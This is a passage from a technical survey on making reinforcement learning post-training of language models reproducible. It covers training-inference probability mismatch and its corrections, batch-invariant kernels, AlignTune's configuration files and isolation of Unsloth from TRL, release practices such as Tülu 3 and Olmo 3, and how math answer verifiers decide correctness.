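In the two-token example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and B a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The average push becomes 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0, so the drift disappears.

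Importance weights can become very large for tokens to which the rollout engine gave a low probability. If it gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.02, that token gets a weight of 20. A few such tokens can dominate a batch, so truncated importance sampling caps the weight, often at 2, which leaves some bias. Weights for whole responses are harder to control because they are products of the token weights. If the training engine's log-probability is 0.01 higher on each of 1,000 tokens, the response gets a weight of about 22,000. Methods that work on whole responses usually cap this weight or reject responses whose weight is too high.

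Zhong and colleagues used VeXact as the reference for testing four such corrections in GRPO. Two rejected responses with too much accumulated mismatch. Rejection based on the gap between the engines worked better than rejection based on the PPO ratio, which also includes changes to the policy since sampling. The other two capped the weights of individual tokens before rejecting responses by the gap between the engines, and both followed the VeXact curve closely. The choice between two KL formulas for adding up the gaps made little difference. Corrections can therefore come close to exact agreement, at least for this model and task. But they discard samples that may have been useful, and a team without an exact engine has no reference for choosing the thresholds.

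Yu and colleagues propose a cap that depends on how confident the model is. A fixed cap of 2 takes effect only when the rollout engine's probability is less than half the training engine's. If the training engine gives a token 0.9, the rollout engine has to give it less than 0.45, which means that the odds differ by a factor of more than 11. If the training engine gives it 0.1, the limit is 0.05, where the odds differ by a factor of only about 2. A fixed cap therefore permits much larger disagreements about probable tokens than about improbable ones. Their calibrated importance sampling uses the cap $1 + \lambda(1 - p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the training engine's probability. With their setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 1.23 for a token with probability 0.9 and 3.07 for one with probability 0.1. They compared it with other methods on five mathematics benchmarks:

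| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 68.5 ± 0.3 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| IcePop (drops tokens outside a fixed range of weights) | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
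| GSPO | 28.9 ± 1.3 | 36.5 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.2 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

The new method has the highest average on all three models, but its lead over IcePop on the first model depends on the threshold $\lambda$. At the other positive values tested, it scored between 32.5 and 34.1, slightly below IcePop. The ranking of the remaining methods varies by model. GSPO comes last on Qwen1.5-MoE, below using no correction, but second on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two papers that each tested only one of these models could reach opposite conclusions about GSPO.

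Score centring, the method of Marek and Ryabinin, removes drift by subtracting the average score from each token's score. A token's score is the gradient of its log-probability, which was +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B in the example. The rollout engine gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, so the average score is 0.1. Subtracting it leaves 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, which average to zero under the same probabilities. The method gives no token an extreme weight, and the correction is zero if the engines agree.

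Score centring requires the rollout engine to report probabilities for many candidate tokens at each position. The implementation by Li and colleagues uses the 128 most probable. Generation for Qwen3-1.7B took 14.7 seconds per step with score centring and 6.7 with importance sampling, but the whole step rose only from 53 to 62 seconds because most of the time went into the update.

None of these corrections removes what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. The corrections make the gradient more accurate for the policy as the training engine computes it, but the finished model runs on an inference engine, which computes different probabilities. The weights that are best under the training engine may therefore not be best in use.

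### Engine numerics and stale weights

The rollout engine can also fall behind. To keep all GPUs busy, asynchronous frameworks generate responses while training continues, so the training engine may have updated its weights several times by the time it receives a response. The resulting difference in probabilities looks the same in a log as a numerical gap. Li and colleagues separate the two causes by having the training engine compute a third probability, using the old weights:

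$$\log \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{q} = \underbrace{\log \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

Here $q$ is the rollout engine's probability, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{now}}$ are the training engine's probabilities with the old and current weights. If these are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.40, the numerical discrepancy, $\log(p_{\text{old}}/q)$, is −0.02 and the policy lag, $\log(p_{\text{now}}/p_{\text{old}})$, is −0.20. Nearly all of the difference between $q$ and $p_{\text{now}}$ then comes from old weights, so better kernels would barely reduce it.

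Over 40 steps of training on Countdown, a number puzzle, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token with the rollout engine in 8-bit precision. With a 16-bit engine that kept its initial weights throughout, the numerical discrepancy was below 0.001, while the policy lag grew a hundredfold. Numerical discrepancy biases every update by about the same amount, but the bias from policy lag grows, because each biased update moves the weights, which increases the lag and the bias of the next update.

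Even two on-policy runs with the same settings end with different models, so Li and colleagues judged each correction against that ordinary variation. They measured the KL divergence between independent on-policy runs and called the average the noise floor. They then measured each corrected model's divergence from an on-policy model and divided it by the noise floor, which gives a numerical measure of statistical reproduction. A ratio near or below 1 means that the corrected model differs from on-policy training no more than an ordinary rerun does. A ratio of 30 means that the correction has failed to keep training close to on-policy, even if the raw divergence looks small.

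For Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over three runs, the results at step 40 were:

| Correction | 8-bit engine: distance | 8-bit engine: accuracy | Stale weights: distance | Stale weights: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 1.0 | 46.5% | 1.0 | 46.5% |
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 0.7 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 0.8 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

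Score centring fully undoes the damage from low precision but fails with stale weights, where importance sampling is more useful. A ranking of the two methods based on only one source of mismatch may therefore not hold for another.

Results for PPO were even less consistent. It tolerated stale weights in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, but in those of Li and colleagues its final distance from on-policy training was 699 times the noise floor. Li and colleagues attribute this to the old policy in the ratio. Their PPO code used the training engine's weights from just before each batch as the old policy, so the clip did not account for lag that had built up earlier. If the ratio instead uses the weights that generated the responses, the clip can limit that lag.

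Their own method, the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), clips the policy lag, centres the numerical discrepancy and copies new weights to the rollout engine when the importance weights become too uneven. On Qwen3-1.7B it reached 51.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.6 for on-policy training, and needed to copy the weights only once in 40 steps. However, each step took 113 seconds, including about 19 for a redundant calculation, compared with 50 for an on-policy step. DLC is therefore useful mainly where copying weights or waiting for responses takes a long time, which was not the case in this experiment.

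Distance from the noise floor is an imperfect measure. With stale weights, combining importance sampling and centring ended at 2.1 times the floor, but accuracy was 14.5 points below on-policy training. On Qwen3-8B, score centring was at 89 times the floor but scored 51.4 per cent, slightly more than DLC, which was at 3.1 times the floor. The distance also depends on the texts used to measure it. Li and colleagues used responses by the initial model, and two runs of a DLC variant that never refreshed the rollout engine fell below the initial model's accuracy while staying within the noise floor. Their outputs had changed on text that the measurement did not cover. The averaging method matters too. DLC's distance on Qwen3-0.6B is 1.9 times the floor when the average divergence is divided by the average floor, and 2.7 times when the ratios of individual runs are averaged.

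The two studies also differ in what counts as on-policy. Li and colleagues' baseline used vLLM in BF16, the kind of mismatched engine that Zhong and colleagues blame for collapse. The results are compatible, because small dense models may show little harm in 40 steps and much more after several hundred. But the noise floor in Li and colleagues' study can't reveal damage that also affects the baseline.

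### Deterministic modes and their speed

SGLang and vLLM now both have modes that make a request's output independent of its batch. These modes are slower because, as *QaRL* (2026) explains, a fixed order of addition prevents the GPU from scheduling work as flexibly as it otherwise would. Xin and colleagues measured the cost with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs:

| Software | Time per output token, compared with the standard engine |
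|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| Detent, in either engine | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

Detent keeps fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. It finds these settings automatically and tunes them for the expected load. Detent's own developers ran the comparison in which it was fastest, and a setting tuned for the wrong kind of workload could make it about four times slower. Still, the results suggest that most of the slowdown comes from how the existing modes work rather than from exactness itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes batch-invariant kernels for training and inference with "minimal performance overhead".

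A deterministic rollout engine alone does not remove the training-inference mismatch. If the training engine uses different kernels, a rerun will repeat the same biased updates. *Miles v0.1* (2026), on a post-training framework built around SGLang, describes how to make the two engines agree exactly. Both engines run the same attention kernel and batch-invariant matrix multiplication. The rollout engine then recomputes the log-probabilities of each finished response in a single pass, so that its calculation has the same shape as the training engine's. In supported configurations, the difference in log-probability is exactly zero, though throughput falls somewhat.

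VeXact offers the same kind of match for verl with FSDP, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates it for vLLM with the training engine TorchTitan on Qwen3 1.7B. Xin and colleagues found that with standard engines, a trainer matched only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent of rollout tokens bit for bit. With Detent's kernels in both the rollout engine and the trainer, it matched all of them, but rollouts took 1.03 times as long per token and a full training step took up to 1.18 times as long.

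### What a bitwise match secures

If sampling uses fixed seeds and the backward pass is also deterministic, a team can repeat an entire reinforcement learning run exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two separate runs of Qwen3-8B with identical training curves. A developer who changes one line of code can then be sure that any difference in the curve comes from that change.

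The match holds only for one setup. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or version of PyTorch may produce different values. According to Zhang and colleagues, H100 and A100 GPUs use different instructions for the same calculation, and spreading a model over a different number of GPUs changes the order in which they add their partial results. Kernels with a fixed tree of additions can remove the differences caused by the number of GPUs, but not those caused by the GPU model. Detent's guarantee likewise applies to one deployment and engine version with unchanged settings. To let others repeat its run exactly, a team therefore has to publish the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the software versions and the kernel settings along with the seeds.

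Another laboratory that uses different hardware or its own implementation should not expect bit-identical results. Two runs with identical curves count as only one in an estimate of how much results vary between seeds.

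## Shared configuration files, interchangeable backends and their isolation

Most teams record the settings of a run in a configuration file. AlignTune treats this file as part of the experiment, to be version-controlled and validated like code. How fully the file determines a run depends on what the toolkit adds between the file and the training loop, and on what other software runs in the same process.

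### From a YAML file to a trainer

AlignTune users can start a run from Python or from the command line. For the command line, they write a file in YAML, a plain-text format for names and values, and pass it to `aligntune train`. Lyngkhoi and colleagues print a sample file for DPO that selects the model Qwen3-0.6B, Anthropic's preference dataset HH-RLHF and the TRL backend.

AlignTune loads the values into a typed object called `RLConfig`, which has sections for the algorithm, model, datasets, training, logging, rewards and caching. A typed object declares what kind of value each field holds, so the program can reject text where it needs a number. For example, PyYAML, a common Python library for reading YAML, reads 0.00005 as a number but 5e-5 as text. Without a type check, the run may crash only when the optimiser tries to use the value.

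A validator then checks that the required fields are present, estimates peak GPU memory and warns about settings that look wrong. It can't determine whether a valid number is a good choice. The paper's DPO examples use learning rates of 0.00005, 0.000005 and 0.000001 for different models, and a validator should accept all three.

AlignTune's backend factory then turns these settings into a trainer. For the sample file, it creates a `TRLDPOTrainer`. If the user changes the backend from "trl" to "unsloth", it creates an `UnslothDPOTrainer` instead. Both trainers have the same methods for training, evaluating and saving a model. A separate loader fetches the dataset, and the trainer passes everything to the chosen library, which computes the loss and updates the weights.

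People who set up TRL and Unsloth by hand have to enter the same settings in two different forms, and a mistake in either one looks like a difference between the libraries. With AlignTune's factory, they write the settings once. The translation from AlignTune's fields to each library's fields still has to be right, but it is in one place where others can check it.

### How importing Unsloth changes TRL

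Python loads an imported library into memory once and keeps it there until the program ends. Other code in the same process can replace parts of the library, which is called monkey patching. Unsloth uses this to replace each TRL trainer it supports with its own version under the same name, and to replace functions in Transformers with faster ones. Code that imports the trainer afterwards gets Unsloth's version, even if the user only wanted TRL.

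The order of two lines in a script can therefore decide which trainer runs:

```python
import unsloth               # replaces TRL's trainers
from trl import SFTTrainer   # gets the replacement
```

If a script imports the trainer before Unsloth, it stores a reference to the original trainer and keeps using it after Unsloth replaces it. Other parts of the program may look up a function only when they need it and get Unsloth's version, so a late import can leave a mixture of original and patched code. In a proposed code change to Unsloth, the contributor oKatanaaa explains that users must import Unsloth before TRL, Transformers and PEFT (the library that supplies LoRA adapters), or the patches have no effect and training may break or run out of memory.

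The sample script in *Unsloth Integration*, a page of Hugging Face's TRL documentation, imports TRL before Unsloth. Someone who copies it could run different trainer code from someone who follows oKatanaaa's advice, even if both use the same model, data and settings.

Which trainers Unsloth patches also depends on which other packages are installed. danielhanchen (2026), in *Silence non-actionable TRL trainer import failures*, explains that Unsloth tries to import each of TRL's trainer modules and skips any that fail. The example is AlignProp, a trainer that needs the image-generation package diffusers. The code change stops Unsloth from printing a message about this every time it starts. That hardly matters for AlignProp, which few people fine-tuning a language model would use, but it means users can't rely on a message to learn which trainers Unsloth has patched.

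### AlignTune's isolation and its test

AlignTune tries to keep Unsloth out of runs that use TRL. When a user selects TRL, the factory sets three environment variables, including `DISABLE_UNSLOTH_FOR_TRL`, and it clears them when the user selects Unsloth. AlignTune also delays importing Unsloth until a run needs it (lazy loading). Users select the backend with a plain string such as "trl", because importing AlignTune's own list of backend types could trigger Unsloth. If Unsloth is missing or incompatible, an error message suggests TRL.

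This should protect a fresh process in which AlignTune controls the imports. It looks less safe when a researcher trains with Unsloth in a notebook and then starts a TRL run without restarting the notebook. The factory sets the variables, but Unsloth has already replaced the functions, and Lyngkhoi and colleagues describe no step that restores the originals. The second run could then use patched code under the label "trl".

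Lazy loading delays Unsloth's import, but Unsloth needs to be imported before Transformers and TRL. If the script has already loaded either library for some other purpose, an Unsloth run may lack some of its patches. It could then be slower or use more memory than it should, which would distort a comparison of backends.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues tested the isolation with pairs of runs that differed only in the backend and the isolation settings. With isolation on, throughput, memory use and metrics matched those of TRL in an environment without Unsloth. With Unsloth selected, the runs were faster and used less memory, as expected, and their final metrics were comparable. They conclude that both backends can share one environment without interfering with each other.

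All of this appears in a single paragraph that gives no numerical results, number of runs or definition of a match, and doesn't name the model. Matching speed and memory use are still fairly good evidence that Unsloth was inactive, since Unsloth normally changes both. Matching metrics are weaker evidence, because the Unsloth runs also ended with comparable metrics.

The paragraph also lacks a result for TRL with Unsloth imported and isolation switched off. Without it, readers can't tell how much damage the interference does, or whether it changes the training results. The case for isolation therefore rests on how Python works, which is convincing, rather than on a measured difference. Testing a TRL run after an Unsloth run in the same process would be just as useful. Neither test needs much compute. Python keeps a list of loaded modules, which shows whether Unsloth is present, and comparing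 the loss and gradient norm on one fixed batch would show whether it changes the computation.

### Separate processes and containers

Starting every run in a new process would be simpler and safer. Processes don't share memory, so functions that Unsloth replaces in one process stay unchanged in another. The same isolation can also block patches that users want to apply. In the forum thread *How to monkey patch vLLM correctly?*, a user replaces an attention function in vLLM, but the model keeps running the original. According to the reply, such patches often fail when made in the main process because vLLM runs the model in a different one. Loading the libraries and model again in a new process usually takes about a minute, which is negligible for a run of several hours.

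| Method | What it separates | What the runs still share |
|---|---|---|
| AlignTune's flags and lazy loading | imports, if AlignTune controls them | memory, installed packages, GPU driver |
| New process | memory and patches | installed packages, GPU driver |
| New process with its own Python environment | also package versions | system libraries, GPU driver |
| Container | also system libraries | GPU driver and hardware |

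Separate Python environments keep one backend's installation from changing the package versions another backend uses, which a new process alone can't do. In a shared environment, installing Unsloth can make the package manager replace TRL or Transformers with a version that Unsloth accepts, and TRL runs then use the new version even if they never import Unsloth. A container, which packages a program with its system libraries, also makes the whole setup easy to pass on to another team.

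If TRL and Unsloth run in separate environments with different versions of PyTorch, differences in their results may come from PyTorch rather than from the backends. AlignTune avoids this by using a single environment. The cleanest design would probably run each backend in a new process but use the same package versions wherever both backends allow it.

### What the sample DPO file leaves open

Lyngkhoi and colleagues call their YAML file a sketch, so nobody should expect it to be complete. It is still a useful test, because people tend to publish files much like it:

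| Setting in the file | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| algorithm DPO, $\beta$ of 0.1 | the objective and the weight of the reference policy | the variant of the DPO loss |
| model Qwen3-0.6B | the name of the model on Hugging Face | its revision, the number format, LoRA or full training |
| backend TRL | the library | its version |
| dataset HH-RLHF, training split, at most 100 samples | the source and amount of data | the revision, and which 100 examples |
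| 100 steps, batch of 4 per device, no accumulation | the number of updates and the batch on each GPU | the number of GPUs |
| learning rate 0.00005 | one number | the optimiser, schedule and warm-up |
| limits of 512 for the sequence, prompt and completion | three lengths | which limit applies to a long pair |
| save and evaluate every 100 steps | the timing | the evaluation data and metrics |
| chat template "auto" | very little | the text the model sees |

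Some of these gaps change the experiment considerably. On one GPU, 100 optimiser updates with a batch of 4 process 400 preference pairs, or four passes over the 100 examples. On eight GPUs, the same file gives a total batch of 32, so 100 updates make 32 passes over the data.

The length limits can also conflict. A prompt of 400 tokens and a completion of 300 each fit within their own limit of 512, but together they exceed the limit for the whole sequence. The trainer has to cut tokens or ignore one of the limits, and the configuration file doesn't specify which.

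With the "auto" setting, the software chooses the chat template. HH-RLHF stores each conversation as one long text with "Human" and "Assistant" labels, so a program has to split it into messages before applying a template. The result may depend on the AlignTune version, the tokenizer files and the rules for splitting. Publishing the final text of one example would remove this uncertainty.

The file doesn't specify a seed, package versions, hardware, or revisions for the model and dataset. The model and dataset are stored in Hugging Face repositories that can change, and a name without a revision normally means the latest version. DPO needs no reward function, but a file for GRPO would also have to identify the version of the reward code.

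The tables in the paper's appendix fill many of these gaps for the actual benchmarks by giving the schedules, LoRA settings, precision and data splits. They list the seed as 42 for the GRPO benchmark but as "Default" for the DPO benchmark, so readers need the library version to know the DPO seed.

The paper also shows why a sample file can be a poor record of an experiment. It includes a script that trains Qwen3-4B as a wealth management assistant, and the appendix lists the hyperparameters for the model in its results. The two agree on the learning rate but on little else:

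| Setting | Sample script | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank and $\alpha$ | 6 and 8 | 16 and 16 |
| Effective batch size | 4 on one GPU | 16 |
| Maximum length | 1,512 | 2,048 |
| Duration | 500 steps, with 50 epochs also set | 3 epochs |

A reader who runs the script to reproduce the wealth management results would train a different model, though the script may be meant only to illustrate the interface. Toolkits could prevent this mismatch by saving the configuration of the run that produced the results, including every default value. AlignTune already builds a typed object that should contain most of these values, so writing it to disk with a list of package versions would take little extra work.

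### The same file after an upgrade

Two runs with the same hyperparameters can differ if the software changes. Lexsi Labs' toolkit *AlignTune* requires Python 3.12 or later and PyTorch 2.0 or later, according to its page on the Python Package Index. These are minimum versions, so an installation next year will probably contain different packages. The page for version 0.1.7 lists checksums that identify AlignTune's own code exactly, but the suggested citation gives the version as 0.0.0. The installation instructions use the current source code rather than a named release, so someone who follows them a month later may get different code.

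A library's defaults can also change while a script stays the same. In August 2025, TRL's switch to token averaging changed the objective of every GRPO script that relied on the default loss type. AlignTune's GRPO benchmark specifies its loss type and reward scaling, so this change does not affect it.

Some defaults depend on another setting. According to Pan, TRL turns on truncated importance sampling when the user chooses vLLM to generate responses. This is a sensible precaution against the training-inference mismatch, but an option most people select for speed then also changes the gradient. Someone who compares runs with and without vLLM may attribute the whole difference to the engine's numerics.

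Changing the rollout engine can affect training even if the trainer stays the same. *vLLM V0 to V1* describes how PipelineRL, a reinforcement learning framework, moved to a new version of vLLM's engine. PipelineRL needed each token's log-probability under the distribution that the engine sampled from, after adjustments such as temperature, but the new engine by default returned log-probabilities computed before those adjustments.

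Suppose a model has two possible next tokens, with logits of 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first token has a probability of 0.73. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, so the engine samples the first token with a probability of 0.88. If the engine returns 0.73 and the trainer correctly computes 0.88, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's is 1.205. With the usual clip range of 0.2, a positive advantage for this token would have no effect on the first update, even though no weights have changed.

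The developers corrected this with one setting, which removed the constant offset in the log-probabilities. The training curves still differed from those of the old version, so they looked for further causes. They had at first suspected that the reinforcement learning objective needed a correction for the mismatch, but adding one straight away could have hidden the faulty setting.

Developers can also easily blame an upgrade for an error that lies elsewhere. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a developer saw rewards fall after upgrading vLLM and tested several explanations inside vLLM's sampling code, but the cause was how the developer's own trainer loaded checkpoints. Because timing alone is weak evidence, a developer who wants to establish that a package is responsible has to change only that package and then change it back.

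*What Broke & Why* describes a project that used EAGLE-3, a small add-on model that proposes several tokens at once for the main model to check. In an early run, the main model accepted about 28 per cent of the proposals. In a later run with the same models on a different version of SGLang, it accepted about 0.05 per cent. The version change may have caused the drop, but the project could not confirm this because it could not fully recover the original launch settings. Saving the exact launch command would probably have made it possible to identify the cause.

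Other changes make old scripts stop at once. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* notes that version 0.10.2 reorganised the command line and that old options such as `--pretrain` no longer work. Such a failure is annoying, but it does less harm to research than a script that runs and trains something else.

The usual protection is to record the exact version of every package and reinstall those versions. Support forums and documentation tend to encourage updating instead. Unsloth's *troubleshooting and faqs* advises people to update whenever they find a problem. This is good advice for someone who wants a working model, but updating in the middle of an experiment can mean that the baseline and the new method run on different code. Old packages can also stop working. *What Broke & Why* also used AutoAWQ, a tool for compressing models. Its developers archived it, a new version of Transformers broke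 its imports, and one of its kernels produced invalid numbers, which the project could not fix. An older version of Transformers might have restored the imports but perhaps not fixed the kernel.

### Why a common interface does not make backends equivalent

With AlignTune, changing one word switches a run from TRL to Unsloth. The shared configuration file gives both backends the same request, but they may not be able to carry it out in the same way. Lyngkhoi and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they don't claim perfect feature parity.

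A backend may lack an algorithm altogether, and it can be hard to find out whether it does. The main text of the AlignTune paper lists GSPO among the algorithms that only TRL supports, but the paper's table of algorithms shows it for both backends. A Lexsi Labs page has the same contradiction, with a table and a demonstration notebook that offer GSPO with Unsloth and a list of Unsloth's algorithms that omits it. Hugging Face's page on Unsloth lists GSPO as a supported method. The paper's main text is therefore probably out of date, but a user can only be sure after running GSPO with Unsloth and checking which trainer AlignTune creates.

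A setting can also cover more in one library than in another. In Hugging Face's Unsloth example, the function that adds LoRA adapters has its own random seed, 3407, separate from the trainer's. If AlignTune passes a seed of 42 only to the trainer, the adapters could still be initialized with seed 3407. Two users could then change "the seed" and vary different parts of the experiment.

With the data type set to "auto", Unsloth uses FP16 on older GPUs such as the V100 and BF16 on newer ones, so two laboratories can run the same file with the same backend and train in different number formats. Qi and colleagues found that the choice between FP16 and BF16 can affect stability in reinforcement learning.

 

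Evaluation defaults can also differ between backends. According to Unsloth, certain memory-saving evaluation settings should have been on by default since June 2025, and its example computes evaluation loss in 16-bit precision. If TRL evaluates in a different format, the two backends can report slightly different losses for the same weights.

Fallbacks are the hardest differences to notice. According to the paper, a user who requests Unsloth on an incompatible machine gets an error that suggests using TRL. The package page advertises "automatic fallback" and automatic backend selection, which sounds more like a silent switch. An error is much better for research, because if a cluster has two kinds of machine and Unsloth fails its checks on one of them, a silent switch would mix TRL runs into results labelled "Unsloth".

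### How other toolkits organise configuration

Most toolkits put a run's settings into one structure, but they differ in what the user selects. TRL has a typed configuration class for each trainer, but some algorithms have no separate name. For example, Hugging Face tells users to run GSPO by keeping the GRPO trainer and changing several fields, including the one that sets the level at which the trainer computes probability ratios. According to Pan, verl registers advantage estimators and policy losses by name so users can combine them, AReaL supplies an example configuration for each algorithm, and NeMo-RL relies on command-line choices and configuration switches.

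Separate configuration fields show more clearly what a run does, but it is easy to forget one. AlignTune instead uses single names such as "grpo" and "gspo", which are convenient but hide the parts, so it depends more on its documentation to explain what each name includes.

OpenRLHF groups its command-line options by the part of the system they control. Options for the policy start with `--actor`, those for the reward with `--reward`, and those for vLLM with `--vllm`. A teaching page by VIPS describes Axolotl as a configuration-driven fine-tuning tool built on Hugging Face's software, and LLaMA-Factory as one with both configuration files and a graphical interface.

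Other toolkits besides AlignTune offer interchangeable backends. rLLM's *unified trainer* uses a string to select either verl or Tinker, a hosted training service. The trainer contains no code for model weights, optimisers or inference servers, which the backend handles. Red Hat's *unsloth and training hub lightning fast lora and qlora fine tuning* (2026) presents Unsloth as the backend for LoRA training in Training Hub. A hosted backend such as Tinker makes experiments harder to reproduce, because users can't pin software that runs on someone else's servers.

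Lyngkhoi and colleagues compare AlignTune with TRL scripts, OpenRLHF and an older library called trlx. AlignTune has all eight features in their table, and OpenRLHF has none in full. OpenRLHF's own documentation gives a different impression:

| Feature | AlignTune's verdict on OpenRLHF | OpenRLHF's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Several backends | no | DeepSpeed and a newer backend, Molt |
| Unified configuration | no | one hierarchical command line for reinforcement learning |
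| Reward model pipeline | no | a guide to training reward models |
| Reward composition | partial | custom reward functions |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing, since OpenRLHF announces Molt as new and it may not have existed when Lyngkhoi and colleagues made their table. Some of the rest comes from definitions. Lyngkhoi and colleagues use "reward model pipeline" to mean a workflow that scores texts with rule-based functions, trains a neural network on those scores and then uses it in PPO. OpenRLHF trains reward models in the usual sense, so a plain "no" is misleading. The table is a reasonable summary of what AlignTune offers, but it is a poor guide to what its competitors lack. It gives no version numbers for the other toolkits and leaves out verl, LLaMA-Factory and Axolotl, which compete with AlignTune more directly than trlx does.

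The isolation of Unsloth from TRL is the only feature that still seems distinctive. Many toolkits don't need it because they never have a single process load two libraries that patch each other.

### Full releases of data, code and checkpoints

A toolkit lets other teams run an experiment, but to check a particular result they also need the data, the settings and preferably the weights from each stage. Toolkits don't guarantee that users will publish any of these. ram-lexsi's *aligntune-testrun-SFT* (2026), the model card of a test run with AlignTune, has a table with the base model, the backend, the type of file and the publication time. The table gives the algorithm only as "finetune" and leaves out the dataset, hyperparameters and package versions, which a published result would need even though a test run hardly does.

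*Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a more detailed recipe. For its final RLHF stage, it names a publicly downloadable reward model and, like AlignTune's sample file, the HH-RLHF dataset. It also reports that 75,815 prompts remained after filtering out empty and otherwise unusable responses. Another team can apply the same filter and compare its count. A different result, such as 80,000, would reveal a discrepancy before training begins.

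The recipe also reports that with prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. This explains why the final stage uses HH-RLHF, but a configuration file for the final model would not record the failed attempt.

The research institute Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints for Tülu 3. The intermediate checkpoints are particularly useful because a team studying reinforcement learning can start from them instead of repeating SFT and preference optimisation. Any difference in its results then comes from the last stage or from evaluation. *Tulu 3* also documents details of that stage that many papers omit, including alternatives that were tested. Ai2 started PPO's value model from a general reward model and set dropout to zero. It compared this with starting the value model from the DPO model, and tried six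 values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 on school mathematics problems.

Ai2 continued this practice with its own models. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes training curves for the 7B reasoning model and a table of hyperparameters for all reinforcement learning experiments, and refers readers to the public code for prompts. If another team's KL divergence rises sharply where the published curve rises slowly, for example, the team can stop its run and look for the cause without waiting for benchmark scores.

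Full releases change too. Ai2 published its RL-Zero 3.0 models, which it trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and later replaced the recipe with version 3.1, which performed considerably better. Version 3.1 included small corrections to the loss calculation, but *Olmo 3* attributes most of the gain to other changes, including an increase in the maximum response length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens. A later paper that reports beating "Olmo 3 RL-Zero" without giving the version could be comparing its method with the weaker recipe. Ai2 documented both versions, so readers can at least find out how much of the claimed improvement a longer response limit might explain.

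## Reward definitions and the software layers that standardise them

A configuration can name the reward function for a reinforcement learning run, but the score depends mostly on the code that implements it. Two teams may both report "a reward of 1 for a correct answer" but score the response "0.5" differently when the answer key has "1/2". Because the reward sets the sign of the advantage, one team's run may reinforce a response that the other team's run suppresses.

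### How verifiers decide that an answer is correct

A mathematics verifier extracts the final answer from the response, cleans it up and compares it with a reference answer. Many verifiers look for the answer inside a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command, so a correct answer in plain text may score zero. A verifier that takes the last number in the response picks the wrong number if the model ends with "as shown in step 3".

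String equality accepts only identical characters, so "0.5" does not match "1/2". A numeric comparison converts both to 0.5 and accepts the answer. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program, which can also show that $(x+1)^2$ equals $x^2+2x+1$. But a symbolic checker can be too tolerant, because it will accept 2/4 even if the problem asks for a fraction in lowest terms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which an exact-match checker rejected 0.028672 although it equals the reference answer, 448/15625.

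*Where the Verifier Fails* (Esther Xin, 2026) tested four verifier configurations by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Rejecting one of these rewrites is always an error, so nobody has to judge individual cases. The audit applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Some of the transformations instead made the answer wrong, to test whether a verifier would still accept it.

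| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs with any verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic checks | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, extracting LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, extracting plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

Math-Verify's two settings give different results on 49.9 per cent of the answer pairs, so a paper that names only the library does not specify which reward it used.

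These percentages don't predict how much reward a real model would lose. About half of the rewrites scored for the LaTeX setting change only whitespace or punctuation, and they cause 93 per cent of its failures. Real responses probably contain fewer stray full stops. Xin also scored each verifier only on the kinds of input it is supposed to handle, so the four were not tested on quite the same inputs. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin made up to cover rare notation, the extraction setting still has a large effect, but the range narrows to between 57.5 and 88.3 per cent. The cascade also overtakes the string normaliser, although the paper describes the ordering as preserved.

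The cascade failed only on inputs it could not parse, and never rejected an equivalent answer that it managed to process. When a check crashes or runs out of time, some libraries assign a reward of zero and others record a missing value. A time limit can also make the reward depend on the computer. If a symbolic comparison takes four seconds on an idle processor and six on a busy one, a five-second limit can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong on the busy one.

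The cascade's numeric check causes a stranger error. It accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $b$ if

$$|a-b| \le 10^{-4}\,|b|$$

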